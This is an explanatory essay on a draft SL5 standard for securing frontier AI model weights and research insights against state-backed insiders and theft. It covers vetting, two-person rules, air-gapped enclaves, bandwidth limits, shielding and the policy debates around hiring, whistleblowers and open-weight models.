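The form is based on the SF-86, the questionnaire Americans fill in to apply for a security clearance. A government investigator can check the answers against police and intelligence files, but a company may use only sources legally open to private employers. It can discover a false degree or an undeclared bankruptcy, but an insider planted by a state, with a real career and no criminal record, would probably pass.

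The task force acknowledges this weakness and gives it as a reason for the two-person rule. Two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any critical operation on the weights. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the protected area. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM used stolen credentials to get around an approval rule, but stolen credentials would not have met a requirement for a second person to be physically present.

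A rough calculation shows how much the rule might help. Suppose that a laboratory has 50 custodians and a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them, independently. The chance that it recruits at least one is about 40%, but the chance that it recruits at least two is only about 9%. With 20 custodians, the chance of recruiting at least two falls below 2%. The 1% figure is invented, and real recruitments are not independent, since one recruit can introduce the next, as Ahmad Abouammo introduced a colleague at Twitter. The calculation still suggests that a laboratory should keep the number of custodians small and not let them choose their partners.

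Escorting visitors could be a considerable burden. A custodian must accompany anyone below SenL-5, including a supplier's technician, throughout a visit. At Meta's rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware faults a day. If each required an hour's visit by an outside technician, with two authorised people watching, the escorts would spend a total of 74 working hours a day on repairs. A laboratory would need to train its own cleared technicians, or leave broken machines switched off until enough had accumulated to justify a visit.

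### Isolated networks and enclaves for the weights

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can include several sites, so researchers could work in a protected office in San Francisco while the computers are in another state. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

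Machines that handle weights directly sit in smaller areas called weight enclaves, each within a single site. An enclave runs only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can develop code interactively there. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models can run experiments more freely in confined environments without direct access to the protected weights.

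The draft standard would seriously hinder laboratories that train one model across several sites. It prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, and transfers too large for the permitted link must travel on encrypted disks. The task force suggests, as a speculative example, that some training might work if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day. The task force is not certain that any long-distance link can be made safe against a leading state, and has asked outside experts for security analysis and better ideas.

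### The bandwidth limit in numbers

Each enclave also has a hardware limit on how much data can leave per second. The limit is supposed to protect the weights even if an intruder has beaten every other defence unnoticed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outbound link allows 1 megabit per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so sending them out would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves each laboratory to choose its own bandwidth limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it fears.

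| What leaves over the link | Assumed size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | About 185 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 500 gigabytes | About 46 days |
| A training program of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| A two-page description of a training method | 6 kilobytes | A twentieth of a second |

A careful thief would need longer to steal the weights, because filling the whole link would attract attention. If the thief could use only a tenth of the capacity without being obvious, transferring the uncompressed file would take about five years.

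The same limit restricts legitimate work. A link of one megabit per second carries 125,000 characters of plain text a second, so about 300 AI agents would fill it if each wrote 400 characters a second. A laboratory that wanted the complete output of 100,000 agents outside the enclave would need 320 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy out the full weights in about 14 hours. The task force therefore suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, without the model's intermediate reasoning. Managers would probably come under regular pressure to raise the limit, so the laboratory should treat any such request as seriously as a request for the weights.

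A bandwidth limit applies only to data sent over cables. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes, so a laboratory still has to control who enters the enclave and what they carry out.

The limit does very little to protect algorithmic insights. The files in the last two rows of the table are so small that any usable link would transmit them quickly, so they lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "size defense".

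In an OpenAI training scenario described in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work between small talk. An isolated network, however expensive, would not stop the employee from giving away secrets in that conversation.

### Shielded buildings and protected chips

The protected areas, called Red Zones, follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The draft standard forbids phones, cameras, microphones and video calls.

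Shielding stops the signals that computers give off from leaving the building. Racks in the weight enclaves need additional shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, letting through only one part in 10 billion of their power. The task force has not decided whether every rack needs that much. In the earlier RAND study, specialists with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought such measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

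A laboratory can choose which building rules to apply depending on whether it worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen ideas. Shielding only the data centre would leave secrets spoken in executives' meeting rooms unprotected.

The task force also wants AI chips that protect the weights from the computers around them. Data should enter and leave the chip encrypted, and even someone with full control of the host computer should be unable to read the chip's memory. Current chips don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of this protection.

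No laboratory can fix this by installing new software. Manufacturers settle such features years before a chip goes on sale, so anyone who wants them has to ask while the design can still change. This shows why the task force started with measures that are slow to put in place. A company that decided in 2028 that it needed SL5, without having asked for the right chips beforehand, might be unable to buy them at any price.

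### Checks on suppliers and outside data

A laboratory following the draft keeps a list of suppliers ranked by importance, assesses them continuously and requires their subcontractors to meet the same terms. It buys critical parts from several sources where possible. It inspects important hardware before use, with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

The laboratory also tests a sample of its AI chips to confirm that their protections work, though a sample can easily miss a few altered chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 have been tampered with and the laboratory examines 1,000 at random, it has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of them, and even then the tests might not reveal the tampering.

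Training data, code and other material from outside first go to a separate staging area, where software screens them and people review whatever it flags. Because this screening is still unreliable, laboratories must record which version of the software checked which data. If a better version appears later, they can recheck the old data and find out which models might be affected.

### What remains unsolved

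The largest open question about staff is whether private vetting can ever be enough. The task force thinks a laboratory may need classified government contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a larger role for the state and outlines a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked joint security work by government and companies sixth in importance, and their agenda includes vetting adapted to AI.

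According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possibility. The memorandum provides an official basis for such help, but it does not show that any laboratory has received useful information about an applicant.

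Government help might also solve a legal problem. When a Californian employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, state law requires the employer to explain the inquiry, obtain written consent and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies can't run proper foreign-influence checks if they have to show the applicant a counterintelligence assessment. If an agency did the assessment, it could keep the sensitive details and give the laboratory only a recommendation. The person investigated would then have little chance to correct mistakes, which the Californian law is meant to let them do.

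Nobody has settled who should certify an SL5 building. For now, the laboratory's own head of security would do it, and the task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The head of security would have an obvious conflict of interest if the company were waiting to train a model in the building.

The draft asks laboratories to test whether data can escape, but lets them decide how often. A test might use a 2-gigabyte decoy, a thousandth the size of the weights in the earlier example. If the limit works, sending the decoy over the link will take at least four and a half hours. Testers with a custodian's access could try to get it out faster, and the laboratory would learn whether the limit holds and whether anyone notices the attempt.

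A clean penetration test would reassure a laboratory only about methods the testers know. An OC5 attacker is, by definition, years ahead of public knowledge, so no commercial team can show that a laboratory would stop one. A laboratory that claims to have reached SL5 will have to rely largely on arguments about its security design, which makes independent certification more important.

*Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the MATS research training programme, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading laboratories in 2026. The work includes measuring how productive researchers are behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks.

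### The objection that security slows research

The companies' main objection is probably the loss of productivity. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that competing AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, quotes DePue and reports that five people familiar with the company described long-standing worries about how widely staff could read one another's work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states, and keeps its most sensitive code in separate, restricted stores.

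Dividing up knowledge keeps colleagues from helping one another. At the highest level of protection for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They also list on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. The experts in their study mostly agreed that these measures were burdensome and that strong security required them, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

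Invented numbers can illustrate that disagreement. Suppose SL5 makes a laboratory 10% less productive, so that a year's work takes about 13.3 months, a delay of 1.3 months. If the laboratory has a five-month lead and a theft would wipe out all of it, the delay is worthwhile once security lowers the chance of theft by about 27 percentage points. A laboratory would refuse if it thought that theft was unlikely or that spies would succeed regardless. The calculation counts only the lost lead, so it understates the benefit if a thief could use the model to cause serious harm.

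The task force can reply that it wants companies to order the chips and plan the buildings now so that they still have a choice later, not to put every researcher in a sealed room immediately. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar argument, based on the fact that construction takes years while AI advances in months. Arnold has written extensively about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so he does not recommend restrictions lightly.

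A better objection may be that laboratories have cheaper problems to solve first. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the main shared code store. Three people with a commercial AI model have far less capability than an OC5 operation. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. A laboratory can fix such weaknesses and order better chips at the same time, but if its security budget is limited, it should probably restrict access to its code before shielding its walls.

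### The burden on foreign-born staff

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 started a public argument about whom laboratories should employ. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report, says that Palmer Luckey of the arms maker Anduril and Shaun Maguire of the investment firm Sequoia Capital again argued for concentrating hiring on US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of extreme naivety about foreign espionage. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, raised similar concerns about foreign employees. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she points out that a spy can learn a company's plans and partners without stealing a model.

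Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had argued the opposite in April. She called foreign recruits a national strategic asset and asked that they get a faster route to citizenship. She estimated that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers are American.

American laboratories depend on talent from abroad. Just Security cites research showing that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. A rule that removed most of these researchers would damage an American laboratory more than many thefts would, and some of them would presumably join its competitors.

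Claims about how many spies there are rest on much weaker evidence. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in an interview that he was 90% sure China already had spies in both companies, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the remark irresponsible. His claim may be true, given how much a foreign service would gain, but Coxon's confidence is not evidence for it. The same article says almost 40% of the laboratories' employees are Chinese, but that figure appears to come from a count of top AI specialists working in the US, not of laboratory employees.

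A citizenship rule would also have missed Abouammo, who is American. A foreign service that could no longer place its own nationals would have more reason to recruit an American with debts.

The task force does not propose such a rule. It lists the screening of non-US citizens to an equal standard as an open question. This is hard because a Californian company can verify a past job in Ohio much more easily than one in a country whose government will not cooperate. Government vetting poses another problem because the US normally grants security clearances only to citizens. A laboratory that replaced private vetting with ordinary clearances could therefore lose the foreign researchers it had hoped to keep.

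Just Security recommends looking at a person's access, contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. American arms-export rules already include a version of this test, based on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents and business ties there. Most employees would need only basic checks, and the few who could move raw weights would receive the most thorough ones. This seems the better approach, though it still affects immigrants more, because they are more likely to have family abroad and a reason to visit.

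In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a blanket restriction on two of Anthropic's models, telling the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the US. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction 18 days after imposing it.

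### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Monitoring becomes stricter at each higher staff level. It consists of occasional criminal-record checks and account reviews at the lowest levels, and close observation of everything custodians do in the protected systems. Just Security also recommends recording employees' prompts to internal AI models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce sensitive information that no stored file contains.

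The government catalogue on which the draft builds encourages security teams to use personnel records, since some insiders quarrel with colleagues or show resentment before they do harm. It also warns of serious privacy concerns. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger may look very similar to a harmful insider, because they may complain to managers, read documents outside their own project and speak to outsiders.

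Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience at OpenAI shows why staff might worry about reporting security weaknesses. In 2023, he wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him the following year. Aschenbrenner said the memo was one of the reasons, which OpenAI denied. If employees believe his account, they may keep quiet about the weaknesses that a security team most needs to hear about.

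A newer dispute arose a few days before Alfozan's arrest became public. OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The researchers published a letter about how the company had treated them. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) describes them as safety researchers and reports that OpenAI alleged a "significant breach of trust". The public facts do not establish who was right, but a company that can define sensitive information, investigate its own staff and decide the punishment needs someone independent of that process to hear complaints.

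A laboratory can protect whistleblowers without first improving its security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this protection at their second level, one level before the software that looks for suspicious behaviour. A laboratory could let employees report dangers to an independent board member and forbid the insider-threat team from examining those messages. It could also limit the closest monitoring to the weight enclaves. A spy could abuse a confidential channel too, but could hardly use it to remove 2 terabytes if it carried only short text messages to one named person.

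The vetting records are also worth stealing. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had filled in the form that the task force wants laboratories to imitate. A list of custodians with their debts, relatives and foreign friends would be very useful to someone planning to recruit one of them. Laboratories that collect such files should protect them about as well as they protect the weights, and delete what they no longer need.

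### Whether theft matters when open models are close behind

Some people doubt that so much protection is worthwhile. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closed models would not keep AI from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. His argument has since become stronger in one respect, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the leading closed ones by only months. A government willing to wait can therefore get similar abilities without recruiting an insider.

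This is a fairly good argument against applying SL5 to every model a company sells. It also affects how slow the link from an enclave has to be. If open models catch up in six months, a thief who needs 185 days to copy the weights gets something the public already has. A thief who compresses the weights and needs 46 days still has several months before open models catch up. The link only has to be slow enough that a theft takes longer than the model's advantage lasts, which is much easier than protecting the weights forever.

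The argument that free models remove the temptation to steal is weaker for the models that the task force has in mind. A laboratory's best internal model can be well ahead of the one it sells, so the gap between open models and the real target is larger than public comparisons suggest. If that model can also speed up AI research, a thief could turn a lead of a few months into a longer one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Washington Post that theft is the fastest and cheapest way for a country to advance.

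The value of an insight to a thief varies more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models with human feedback. Anyone who had obtained the method before its publication could have improved every later model they built. Other insights lose their value within weeks. A laboratory could reasonably reserve its strictest rules for the few ideas that will still matter in two years and let its researchers discuss the rest.

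Open-weight models do even less to reduce concern about sabotage. A government that has fallen behind may prefer to damage a competitor's next model rather than copy the current one. Having an earlier model available for download would not help the laboratory detect tampering with the new one's training data.
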